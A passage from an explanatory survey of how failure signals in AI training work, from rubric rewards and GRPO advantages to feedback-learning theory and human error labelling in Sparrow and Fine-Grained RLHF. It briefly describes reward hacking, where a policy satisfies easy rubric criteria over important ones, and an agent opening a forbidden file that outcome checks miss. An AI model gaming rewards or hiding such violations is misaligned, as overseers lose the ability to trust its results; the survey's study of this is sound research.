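# Attributed and unattributed failure signals in AI training and oversight

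## What a failure signal can tell

A failure signal is any message, in numbers or words, that marks an AI system's output or action as unacceptable. An unattributed signal, or flag, gives only the verdict, such as a "fail", a thumbs-down or a single low score. An attributed signal also names the criterion that the output violated, where a criterion is one requirement or prohibition that someone could check on its own. Developers of large language models work with both kinds, which come from human labellers, from other models that grade outputs, and from monitors, which watch a model's outputs or actions and raise alerts. The difference matters because whoever receives the signal has to act on it, and a bare "fail" doesn't show which of several things to change.

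### One failure, reported five ways

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train language models, gives a prompt that works well as a running example. A museum curator wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on mysteries of the ancient world. Lambert lists ten requirements for the answer; four are enough here:

1. The answer names exactly five artefacts.
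2. Each comes from a different culture and period.
3. Each has a short account of its historical significance.
4. Each has a short account of its mysterious origins.

Suppose an assistant proposes the Phaistos Disc, the Antikythera mechanism, a stone sphere from Costa Rica, a Roman dodecahedron and the Lycurgus Cup, with a decent paragraph on each. The dodecahedron and the Lycurgus Cup are both Roman, so the answer fails requirement 2 but meets requirements 1, 3 and 4. Here is the same failure in five forms.

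| Form | What the recipient gets | Names the criterion? | Gives the place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | "Fail" | No | No |
| Named criterion | "Fails requirement 2" | Yes | No |
| Marked passage | The paragraph on the Lycurgus Cup, highlighted | No | Yes |
| Explanation | "The dodecahedron and the cup are both Roman, and each object needs its own culture" | Yes | Yes |
| Correction | The same answer with a bronze mask from Sanxingdui, in China, in place of the cup | No | Yes, by comparison |

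The correction is the only form of failure signal that contains an acceptable answer, but the recipient still has to work out the reason for the change. Someone who compared the two versions might conclude that the curator dislikes glassware.

The marked passage leaves the same gap, and its location is partly arbitrary. The fault lies in the relation between two entries, so a labeller could just as well have highlighted the dodecahedron. Missing content is even harder to mark, because there is nothing to highlight. When Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues designed a scheme for marking errors in machine translations (*Error Span Annotation*, 2024), they added a special tag for omissions to deal with this problem.

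A failure signal can combine several forms. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), human annotators highlighted each error, then submitted a minimally corrected translation and an optional comment.

### Attribution, localisation and aggregation

Attribution identifies which criterion the output violated. Localisation identifies where in the output the fault is. Aggregation is the rule that combines several verdicts into one result, which in training is usually a single reward. A signal can have any one of these without the other two, though a heading like "detailed feedback" makes them easy to confuse.

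A simple rubric produces only attribution. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually with weights, and a judge is a model that decides whether an output meets a criterion. A judge that worked through the four museum requirements would return yes, no, yes, yes. That list shows which requirement the output failed but not where the fault is, and it gives no overall score until someone applies a rule to combine the answers.

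The standard example of localisation on its own is the process reward model, which scores each step of a chain of reasoning. Lambert describes the usual labels as −1 for an incorrect step, 0 for a neutral one and 1 for a correct one. A −1 on the third step of a maths solution does not show whether the error was a slip in arithmetic or a misread question. Such labels can still be useful. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported better results from rewarding each correct step than from rewarding only a correct final answer.

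If a program computes the museum answer's score, 3 out of 4 or 0.75, and discards the verdicts, only the aggregate remains, and nobody can tell from it which requirement failed. The score also depends on the aggregation rule. Under a veto, where one violated criterion cancels the whole reward, the same four verdicts would give 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies a rule of this sort to criteria marked as essential.

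Human labelling can also separate describing an error from scoring it. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics, a scheme for labelling translation errors, annotators record each error's category and severity but give no score. According to *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023), the score is calculated afterwards from a table of weights. A team can therefore change the weights without relabelling the errors.

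This option isn't available with a holistic judge, which considers the whole rubric and returns a single verdict, because the aggregation happens inside the judge, where no one can inspect or adjust it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) informally estimates how much information is lost. When a holistic judge compares two answers on K equally weighted criteria, the information the comparison gives about any one criterion shrinks to the order of 1/K². That is about a sixteenth for four criteria and about a hundredth for ten.

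A judge can both name a failure and locate it. In *DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, the judge rates each criterion and cites the steps of the run that justify the rating.

### Who receives the signal

Attribution in a failure signal can help a recipient only if it reaches them. The recipients that matter are the model being trained, the developer who reads the logs, and the human reviewer who has to decide a single case.

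*Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the developer can get much more detail about failures than the model does. The system uses questions and rubrics generated from roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents, with 5 to 10 weighted criteria per question. For each answer, the judge returns a score on every criterion, a total and a brief justification, but "The optimizer receives only a scalar reward". Each training step covers 64 prompts with 32 answers each, so the judge produces roughly 10,000 to 20,000 criterion scores, while the update uses only 2,048 numbers, one per answer. A developer who stores the judge's output can look up which criteria fail most often, but the model doesn't receive that breakdown.

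It would be wrong to conclude that the names are wasted on training. Bhattarai and colleagues argue that the single number is a better number because it came from a rubric, and they give two reasons. One is partial credit. A pass/fail check has two reward levels, while four yes/no criteria yield five levels with equal weights and up to sixteen if the weights differ suitably. Early in training, when nearly every answer is bad, those extra levels still separate the bad from the slightly less bad. The other reason is noise. If the judge's errors on different criteria are independent, they partly cancel, and with four equal weights the variance of the total is a quarter of the variance on one criterion. (Errors that the criteria share do not cancel, as they acknowledge.)

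They call part of this "localization", but in the terms used here it is attribution during measurement, followed by aggregation, so no individual criterion or passage reaches the update separately. Any experiment on the value of naming has to distinguish attribution during measurement from attribution that reaches the update, because a rubric can beat a holistic score through better measurement alone.

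The learning model can also receive a failure signal as text. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that use natural-language feedback and sorts them by when the feedback takes effect. A message that step 3 contains an error, placed in the model's context while it works, can redirect that attempt but doesn't change the weights. Training on the same message can change how the model behaves on every later task. Training methods also differ in how much of the message they keep. Some train on the full critique (a written assessment of what is wrong), some use it only to filter examples, some reduce it to a score per step, and preference training reduces it to one number comparing two answers.

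Developers and reviewers use the reason given for a failure differently. A developer looks across thousands of cases and can change the training data, the rubric or the judge. One wrong label therefore does little harm, but consistent mislabelling can misdirect weeks of debugging. A reviewer must decide about a single case, such as whether to block an action. A good reason saves the reviewer from searching the whole record, though a bad one may draw attention to the wrong part of it.

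### From preferences and verdicts to a weight update

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the classic method for using human judgements to change a language model. Lambert divides it into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better, and use these choices to train a reward model. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

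The reward model is itself a language model, modified so that it takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. Its usual training rule assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(1 \text{ preferred to } 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Equal scores give each option a predicted 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring option about 73%. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these percentages. Training adjusts the scores to fit the choices people made.

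The reason for a choice is lost as soon as the choice is recorded. A labeller may have rejected the museum answer because of the second Roman object, but the data show only that the labeller rejected it. Over many comparisons, the reward model may learn to penalise repeated cultures, but it may also learn to penalise something else that happened to appear with them.

Rubrics offer another source of rewards. Lambert dates their rise to late 2024 and 2025, when developers wanted to use reinforcement learning on prompts that have no single checkable answer. In the common version, as Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, set it out, the judge gives each criterion j a verdict z of 1 or 0, each criterion has a point value s, and the reward is

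$$R = \frac{\sum_j s_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\, s_j > 0} s_j}$$

Prohibitions have negative point values, and for them z = 1 means that the answer did the forbidden thing. With one point per requirement, the museum answer earns 3/4. If the rubric also had a criterion "invents a fact about an artefact", worth −1, and the answer invented one, the reward would fall to (3 − 1)/4, or 0.5.

The policy update needs one more ingredient, a baseline, since 0.75 is good or bad only in comparison with something. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second large model to predict how well an answer will do. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples a group of answers to the same prompt (64 of them in that work) and uses their average reward as the baseline. The advantage of answer i in a group of G is

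$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. A positive advantage makes the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words) more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Further terms in the objective limit how far the policy can move.

For example, four answers to the museum prompt might score 0.75, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5. The first is the one with two Roman objects, the second covers five cultures but omits the mysterious origins, and the third and fourth each fail two requirements. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation 0.125, which gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The first two answers get the same advantage even though they failed for different reasons. Because every token shares its answer's advantage, the update also makes the paragraph on the Lycurgus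 Cup more likely, along with the rest of its answer. Zhu and colleagues identify both effects as weaknesses of standard training on rubrics.

If the first two answers are instead grouped with two perfect answers scoring 1.0, the mean rises to 0.875 and the Roman answer's advantage flips to −1, even though the answer and its fault are unchanged. If all four answers score 0.75, the standard deviation is zero and can't be used as a divisor, so the system of Bhattarai and colleagues sets the advantage to zero. The group then contributes no reward signal to the update, even though the judge has found a nameable violation in every answer.

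Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies differences in reward, most strongly when the rewards in a group are nearly all alike. In the first group, it turned a difference of 0.125 into a full point. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division, so the Roman answer in that group would get +0.125. The drawback is that this variant gives less weight to hard prompts where only one or two answers succeed, which may be the ones most worth learning from.

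GRPO can also use the location of a failure. *DeepSeekMath* tested a version in which a process reward model scores every reasoning step, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it. Different parts of one answer can then receive different advantages, but these are still not tied to any criterion.

### What the evidence has to settle

It is not obvious that naming the failed criterion speeds up learning. A flag on the museum answer could mean that the answer failed any of four requirements. Naming the requirement removes that ambiguity, but only if the learner's update or context includes the name. Tayal and colleagues write that it remains unclear when verbal feedback reduces the number of examples a model needs or improves the resulting policy. The cleanest experiments would keep the verdicts fixed and vary only whether the learner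 receives them separately or combined.

Naming might also make reward hacking easier, where a policy raises the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes one way this could happen. If each criterion earns a fixed share of the reward however hard it is to satisfy, a policy can satisfy easy criteria, such as counting to five, instead of the one that matters, such as giving an accurate account of a disputed object's origins. Single scores can be gamed too, so the useful comparison is between the two kinds of signal under similar training pressure.

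Developers need to find the cause of a failure, but a named criterion such as "Fails requirement 2" describes a symptom. The assistant may not have known that the cup was Roman, may have lost track of its own list, or may have ignored the requirement. Each of these needs a different fix.

Attaching reasons to a failure signal helps human reviewers if it saves them more time than it takes to produce the reasons and check the wrong ones. It saves no time if the reviewer has to verify each reason from scratch.

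## How much a learner can infer from a flag or a named failure

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria, and a model's answers fail each one 10% of the time, independently of the others. An answer passes all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so a flag that fires on any violation fires on about 65% of answers. Information theory measures what such a signal carries in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. A flag that fires with probability q carries

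$$h(q) = -q \log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits on average, which is about 0.93 for q = 0.65. The full list of ten verdicts carries 10 × h(0.1), or about 4.7 bits. A signal that names only the first failed criterion on the list carries about 3.1.

The gap depends heavily on how often the model fails:

| Chance of failing each criterion | Flag fires on | Bits in the flag | Bits in the first failed criterion | Bits in all ten verdicts |
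|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% of answers | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 65% of answers | 0.93 | 3.05 | 4.69 |
| 50% | 99.9% of answers | 0.01 | 2.00 | 10 |

A model that fails half its criteria, as is common early in training, sets off the flag almost every time, so the flag gives the learner almost no information. A model that rarely fails usually breaks one criterion at a time, so naming one failed criterion is nearly as informative as listing them all. If all ten criteria always fail together, perhaps because they all depend on whether the model understood the question, the list is no more informative than the flag.

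The number of bits in a signal is only an upper limit on what a learner can use. A learner that has never seen the numbered requirements can infer from "Fails requirement 2" only that the answer failed. The information also has to be relevant to the goal. A count of the commas in the museum answer would carry more bits than any flag, but it wouldn't help anyone choose artefacts.

### Learning by ruling out hypotheses

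*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) makes both conditions precise. In its model, a learner repeatedly chooses an action, such as an answer to a prompt, and receives text in return. Each action also earns a reward between 0 and 1, but the learner never sees it and has to work out from the text alone which actions earn the most.

The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, each describing the problem fully enough to determine the reward and the feedback for every action. For the museum prompt, one hypothesis might be that the curator wants five objects from five cultures, and another that the curator wants five objects and doesn't mind where they come from.

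A hypothesis verifier takes an action a, feedback o and a hypothesis η, and returns a loss ℓ(a, o, η), which is 0 if the feedback fits the hypothesis and up to 1 if it doesn't. Xu and colleagues give the example of a coin whose chance of heads is 0, 0.1 or 0.5. The learner bets on heads and receives the word "match", which rules out 0. A further hint that the coin favours tails would also rule out 0.5.

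Their measure of difficulty is the transfer eluder dimension. An untried action is informative if two hypotheses that both fit all the feedback so far predict clearly different rewards for it. The dimension is the length of the longest possible sequence of actions in which each action is informative when the learner reaches it. If the dimension is small, the learner needs only a little feedback to identify the good actions.

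In symbols, an action a is ε-dependent on earlier actions a₁, …, aₙ if every pair of hypotheses η and η′ that satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{O\sim f_{\eta'}(a_i)}[\ell(a_i,O,\eta)] - \ell^{\min}_{\eta'}(a_i)\Big)\le \varepsilon^2$$

also satisfies

$$\lvert r_\eta(a) - r_{\eta'}(a)\rvert \le \varepsilon$$

Here f is the distribution of feedback an action would receive if η′ were true, ℓ^min is the lowest expected loss any hypothesis could achieve on that feedback, and r is the reward a hypothesis predicts. The sum is small when feedback generated under η′ gives little reason to reject η. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, no action is ε′-dependent on the ones before it.

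Xu and colleagues apply this to a reasoning problem with one correct solution of L steps, where the learner has |S| options for each step. The last column shows the result for ten options and five steps.

| Feedback on an attempt | Order of the dimension | With ten options and five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail reward | $\lvert S\rvert^L$ | 100,000 |
| Index of the first wrong step | $\lvert S\rvert L$ | 50 |
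| Correction of the first wrong step | $L$ | 5 |
| The full correct solution | constant | 1 |

The numbers are roughly how many attempts a person would need to open a five-digit combination lock by trial and error. With pass/fail feedback, each wrong attempt rules out one of 100,000 combinations. With the index of the first wrong digit, the person can solve one position at a time, in at most ten tries per position. With corrections, every wrong attempt reveals at least one correct digit. On a first random attempt, the pass/fail signal carries about 0.0002 bits of information and the index about 0.52.

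Xu and colleagues call the index an "explanation", but it gives a location without naming a criterion, so the fall from 100,000 to 50 is an argument for localisation. The reduction comes from splitting one search over whole solutions into five small searches. Naming a criterion could produce the same reduction if each criterion depended on a separate part of the answer. But the museum requirement about cultures depends on all five entries, so naming it still leaves ten pairs of objects to compare.

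In a second example, closer to a full list of verdicts, the learner has to guess a string of L zeros and ones, and the feedback marks every digit right or wrong. The transfer eluder dimension is 1, whereas learning from the pass/fail reward takes on the order of 2^L attempts. Part of this gain comes from having only two options per digit, because a wrong 0 has to be a 1. With ten options per position and a verdict on each position, the person at the lock could search all five positions at once but would still need up to ten attempts.

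These results rest on strong assumptions. One of the hypotheses must be true. The learner must know what reward each hypothesis implies and be able to judge whether feedback fits a hypothesis, which is the formal version of being able to interpret it. The feedback must also be unbiased, so that on average the true hypothesis fits it at least as well as any other. Verifier errors that average out do no lasting harm, but if systematic errors can make the true hypothesis look worse than the best-fitting one by an average of Δ, the bound on lost reward gains a term that grows with every round, at a rate of order √Δ. A judge that keeps naming the wrong criterion would cause this kind of error, and more feedback from the same judge wouldn't remove it.

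Given the assumptions, Xu and colleagues prove that feedback which discriminates between rewards is no harder to learn from than the reward itself. "Discriminates" means that whenever two hypotheses predict different rewards for an action, the feedback on that action also separates them. Formally, there must be a constant C such that

$$\lvert r_\eta(a)-r_{\eta'}(a)\rvert^2 \le C\;\mathbb{E}_{o\sim f_\eta(a)}\big[\ell(a,o,\eta')-\ell^{\min}_\eta(a)\big]$$

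The transfer eluder dimension, with the loss scaled by C, is then no larger than the ordinary eluder dimension, a 2013 measure that uses only rewards. A full list of verdicts meets the condition if the learner can compute the reward from it. A single named failure may not meet it, because under partial credit the learner can't compute the score from "Fails requirement 2" without knowing whether requirements 3 and 4 also failed.

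The paper also gives an algorithm, HELiX, with a guarantee of this kind. After each round, HELiX discards the hypotheses that fit the accumulated feedback much worse than the best one. If the remaining hypotheses agree on a best action, it takes that action. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest reward predicted by any remaining hypothesis. Over T rounds, the total reward lost grows at most like T^(3/4) times the square root of the dimension, ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor for the size of the hypothesis set. Halving the guaranteed average loss per round therefore takes 16 times as many rounds. With a squared-error verifier, the rate improves to √T, and halving the average loss takes four times as many rounds.

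In the practical version, Xu and colleagues prompt a language model to propose several hypotheses and the best action under each, then to score every action under every hypothesis. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet playing Battleship and Minesweeper, this method collected more reward than a baseline in which the model wrote one chain of thought and acted on it. Both agents received the same kind of feedback, so the experiments test the exploration method but not whether more detailed feedback helps.

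Applying these results to training calls for caution, for two reasons. First, a large dimension doesn't prove that learning is slow. If feedback reveals the best action but nothing about the other rewards, the dimension can be infinite even though the learner needs only one attempt. Second, the model describes a learner that reads the text. A policy updated by GRPO with one number per answer has no hypothesis verifier, so it can't get the exponential savings.

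### Splitting a run into segments

Numerical feedback can also be more or less fine-grained. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, divide a run of H steps into m equal segments and give the learner one signal at the end of each. With m = 1 there is one signal for the whole run, and with m = H there is one for every step. Each signal is tied to a particular segment but not to any particular criterion.

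Du and colleagues compare two kinds of feedback on a segment. Sum feedback is the segment's total reward plus noise. Binary feedback is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the chance of a thumbs-up rises with the total reward along the same S-shaped curve that reward models use for preferences. The researchers measure performance by regret, the total reward the learner loses compared with always following the best policy.

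With binary feedback, their bound on regret contains the factor

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

where r_max is the largest possible reward for one step. They also prove that no algorithm can escape an exponential factor of nearly this size. For H = 100 and r_max = 0.5, the factor is about 72 billion with one segment, 148 with five and 3.5 with twenty. With sum feedback, the best achievable regret over K runs grows like √(HK) however many segments there are, apart from logarithmic factors.

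The exponential comes from the flat ends of the curve. A segment worth 1 gets a thumbs-up 73% of the time and a segment worth 0 gets one 50% of the time, so a few dozen ratings are enough to tell them apart. Segments worth 11 and 10 both get a thumbs-up more than 99.99% of the time, so thousands of ratings might all be thumbs-up. Shorter segments have smaller totals, which keeps the ratings on the steep part of the curve. Sum feedback has no flat ends. Splitting the run gives the learner more numbers, but each covers less of the run. The learner only needs a good estimate of the expected total, and Du and colleagues find that the two effects cancel.

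Their simulations agree with the theory, though the problems were small, with at most nine states. In runs of 100 steps, regret under binary feedback rose sharply as the number of segments fell from 20 to 1. Regret under sum feedback changed little and was slightly lower when there were many segments.

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) extends the analysis to problems with too many states to list, where the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The same contrast holds, with the same exponential factor for binary feedback and no real dependence on m for sums. Letting the algorithm choose where to cut each run, based on what happened in it, changed the regret bound only by logarithmic factors, and equal segments gave the best bound. At least in worst-case guarantees, the number of cuts matters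 much more than their placement.

These theorems are about segments of time, so applying them to criteria is an analogy. The analogy is suggestive because a flag resembles a single thumbs-down for a whole run, and a weighted rubric score resembles a sum. If it holds, splitting a verdict into criteria should help most when the alternative is a bare pass or fail, and less when the developer already has a graded total. This fits Bhattarai and colleagues' argument about partial credit.

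### When a final score is nearly enough

Step labels are expensive. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of a compliance assistant that works through 12 intermediate steps of legal reasoning. Step-level supervision needs a label for every step, while outcome supervision needs one only for the final verdict. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) argue in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that much of the step-level labelling may be statistically unnecessary.

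They consider a fixed dataset of n runs, each with a record of its total reward. Their method looks for a function that assigns a reward to every step so that the sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible. It uses that function to fill in the missing step rewards and passes the completed data to any algorithm that expects them. For any policy π, the error in its estimated reward is at most of the order of

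$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(\lvert\mathcal{R}\rvert/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability 1 − δ, where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often π takes some action in some state and how often the policy that produced the data did. Guarantees for learning from step rewards depend on C too, so what the learner pays for having only totals is a polynomial in H, with no exponential.

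When a learner sees only the total for each run, an overestimate on one step could cancel an underestimate on another. A small example shows why this does little damage. Suppose every run enters a junction by route A or B and leaves by route C or D, and the totals are 7 for AC, 4 for AD, 5 for BC and 2 for BD. The learner can't tell how much of the 7 came from A and how much from C. But A beats B by 2 whichever exit follows, and C beats D by 3 whichever entrance came first, so the learner can still tell that AC is the best route. Jia and colleagues prove a more general result. If the data pass through a state often, errors before and after that state can't vary much without showing up in the totals.

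They conclude that any advantage of step labels in practice probably comes from the limits of current algorithms. Standard GRPO may have such a limit, since it doesn't estimate which steps explain the total rewards. Token-level credit methods are designed to address this.

Developers can also estimate the value of a step by running the policy many times from that point and checking how often it succeeds. Jia and colleagues prove that a step's advantage, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average choice at that point, is a sound step reward whichever policy supplies the estimates. This is not true of the Q-value, the expected total reward from that point onwards, because adding up Q-values counts later rewards repeatedly. In one constructed problem, the policy that maximises the sum of Q-values falls short of the best policy by at least a third of the maximum reward.

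*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the question to learners that gather their own data. If some fixed mix of data could cover whatever the candidate policies might do, learning from outcome rewards takes only about H times as many runs as learning from step rewards, where H is the number of steps in a run. But the paper also constructs a two-step problem in which the number of runs needed grows like d² with step rewards and exponentially in d with only their total, where d is the number of parameters in the reward function. The step rewards have a simple known form that an algorithm can exploit, and that form is lost when they are added together.

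### How both lines of theory can be right

Du and colleagues prove that splitting a thumbs-down into feedback on segments of a run can help exponentially, while Jia and colleagues prove that feedback on a whole run is nearly as good as feedback on each step. The two results agree when the feedback is a sum of rewards. They differ on yes/no signals because they make different assumptions about V, the largest possible total reward for a run. Jia and colleagues treat V as a constant, and when they extend their theorem to preferences between two runs, the bound contains the factor e^(2V). Du and colleagues let V grow with the length of the run. If V is 1, the factor in Du and colleagues' bound for a single segment is only about 1.6, so splitting can improve very little. If V is 50, both bounds are extremely large.

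A developer can tell roughly which case applies from how often the flag fires. A flag that fires on nearly every run, or on hardly any, is on the flat part of the curve. This case is also the bottom row of the bits table, and it produces GRPO's groups with identical rewards.

Coverage is a harder problem for language models. The junction argument requires different beginnings to lead to the same state, but when a model writes token by token, the state is usually the whole text so far, in which case different beginnings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing a method for training directly on preferences, that the data must then cover entire runs. An entire run can be far more likely under a new policy than under the old one. If the new policy is twice as likely to make each of 20 choices, it is about a million times as likely to produce the whole sequence.

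Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, works in this regime and reaches a much gloomier result. The question is whether a learner can tell from final outcomes if step t of an H-step process was sound. Each later step blurs the evidence, so that at most a fraction η of it survives. With n outcomes and an initial difference of size Δ² between a good step and a bad one, the learner can only judge steps within about

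$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

steps of the end. A million outcomes reach back about 110 steps if η = 0.9 and Δ² = 0.1, but only 32 if η = 0.7. Doubling the data in the first case adds fewer than seven steps. Sampling many answers from the same starting point, as GRPO does, doesn't help much either if their outcomes are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1 between pairs, a group of any size is worth at most ten independent samples. Emadi places the result outside the theorem of Jia and colleagues because the coverage ratio here grows exponentially with the length of the process.

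How much this limit matters depends on why anyone wants to judge the early step. If the evidence fades because later steps erase the difference between a good early step and a bad one, the early step also has little effect on success. In Emadi's example with η = 0.9, replacing a good step with a bad one 110 steps from the end changes the success rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. A learner that only needs correct final answers loses little by misjudging one such step, though a long run may contain many.

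Some steps matter even when they don't affect the outcome. Suppose an agent opens a forbidden file early in a task and then completes the task properly. It would have passed without the violation too, so no number of outcome labels will expose the problem. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a model trained only to predict outcomes must encode information about individual steps in its written reasoning, provided that the steps largely determine the outcome and the input alone doesn't give the outcome away. Opening the forbidden file doesn't affect the outcome, so the learner needs a signal that checks for the violation directly.

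## Human labels that mark the type of error

Standard RLHF doesn't record why a person preferred an answer, so a developer who cares about a specific violation has to ask labellers about it directly. Since 2022, researchers have had people check answers against one rule at a time, mark faulty passages by type, or tick reasons for their preferences.

### What a bare preference leaves out

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which values a reward model had learned from 160,800 choices between answers. Anthropic had released the dataset to teach models to be helpful and harmless, but the data don't record whether helpfulness or harmlessness decided each choice. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo mark every answer for 19 features. Two were the intended values, and the other 17 were things a reward model might pick up by accident, such as eloquence or a positive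 tone. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how many points each feature added to an answer's score.

Before training on this dataset, the reward model took 0.85 points off harmless answers. Afterwards it added 2.09 points to them, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. The model had therefore learned to reward harmlessness, as intended, but it still added 0.81 points for eloquence, down from 1.40.

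After training, the reward model still gave the higher score to the answer the human had rejected in 26% of pairs. It's hard to know whether the model or the human was wrong. Where GPT-4 Turbo preferred one answer, its choice matched the human's in 86% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked the same way as the human throughout training, but in only 34% of those it had ranked the opposite way throughout. This suggests that some of the reward model's apparent errors are noise in the human labels. GPT-4 Turbo rated the two answers as equally helpful and equally harmless in 73% of all pairs. Its labels aren't fully stable either, since other models sometimes labelled the same answers differently.

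A newer method doesn't need a list of features in advance. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the two answers in each pair, for seven datasets. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents each input with a few features from a larger set. In votes from LMArena, a public site where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In the Anthropic dataset, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. Developers often mix such datasets, and nothing in the labels indicates that the datasets conflict.

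Some annotators in one of the datasets had also explained their choices in writing. About 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the features the method found in the pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen features. Developers can thus recover some of the missing reasons afterwards, but only as correlations. Asking annotators when they make the choice is more direct, but Movva and colleagues point out that people aren't very good at describing their own reasoning.

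### Asking about one rule at a time

DeepMind's Sparrow, a chatbot that could search Google for evidence, was an early attempt to ask raters what type of error a model had made. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules for it, such as "Do not offer financial advice". In one task, a rater saw a single rule, tried to talk the model into breaking it, and then judged whether it had. In another, raters picked the best of several replies without considering the rules.

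Glaese and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each task. The rule model took a dialogue and the text of a rule and estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken it. During reinforcement learning, they averaged the rule scores and added the result to the preference score, along with automatic checks on validity and length. Naming the rules improved the measurement of violations and let the researchers collect data on particular weaknesses, but the policy received only one number per reply, which did not identify the rule it had broken.

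The final system broke a rule in 8% of conversations in which raters tried to make it do so. Training on preferences alone had made replies more popular but also increased violations, a fairly direct sign that raters' overall preferences did not fully reflect whether a reply broke the rules. Many of the people choosing replies had never done the rule task and may have picked rule-breaking ones without noticing.

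Sparrow did no better than the baselines on the rules against stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. The researchers had collected less data on these rules to protect the raters' well-being. They also suspected that search results sometimes gave the model convincing support for answers it shouldn't have given.

Glaese and colleagues also compared specific rules with a single general rule against harmful statements. They collected 1,078 dialogues, about half aimed at a specific harm and the rest at the general rule, and had other raters judge every dialogue against every rule. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the raters' agreement was 0.37 on whether a dialogue broke the general rule and 0.53 on whether it broke any of the specific rules.

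Two classifiers were trained on the same dialogues and verdicts to predict whether a dialogue broke any rule. One learned from the separate verdict on each rule, and the other learned from those verdicts merged into a single "safe" or "unsafe" label. The first ranked a violating dialogue above a clean one 85% of the time, and the second did so 77% of the time. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%.

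This comparison nearly isolates the effect of keeping the verdicts separate, but some of the gap may come from differences in the classifiers' design. The first read the text of the rule and answered yes or no in words, while the second used a new output layer on the same language model.

A list of specific rules can also miss some harms, which is reason enough to keep a catch-all question. At least 19 of 566 dialogues aimed at the general rule exposed harms that none of the specific rules covered, mostly misinformation or dangerous disclosures.

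### Three kinds of error at three levels of detail

Fine-Grained RLHF is the founding experiment in training on both the type and the location of an error. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained T5-large, a small model by present standards, to write paragraph-length answers to ambiguous factual questions from Wikipedia passages. Their dataset has 3,853 questions for training, 500 for development and 948 for testing. They taught the model the basic task with human-written answers to 1,000 of the training questions, then had crowdworkers label its answers to the rest.

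The workers looked for three kinds of error, each of which the reward models handled at a different level of detail, or "density":

- irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, for each sub-sentence (a stretch of text between commas or semicolons)
- incorrect or unverifiable facts, for each sentence
- missing information, for the whole answer

For comparison, the same workers also judged four answers to each question against one another, pair by pair, without giving reasons.

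Wu and colleagues trained one reward model per category. The first two return +1 for a segment without an error and −1 for a segment with one, and the third gives the whole answer a score. The combined reward for token t is

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\;\sum_{j:\,T_j^k = t} w_k\,R_k(x, y, j)\;-\;\beta \log\frac{P_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{P_{\text{init}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here x is the question, y is the answer, and T is the position where segment j of category k ends, so each reward comes at the end of the segment it applies to. The weights w were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. The last term discourages the policy from drifting too far from its starting model by comparing the probabilities that the two models give token a after the preceding text s.

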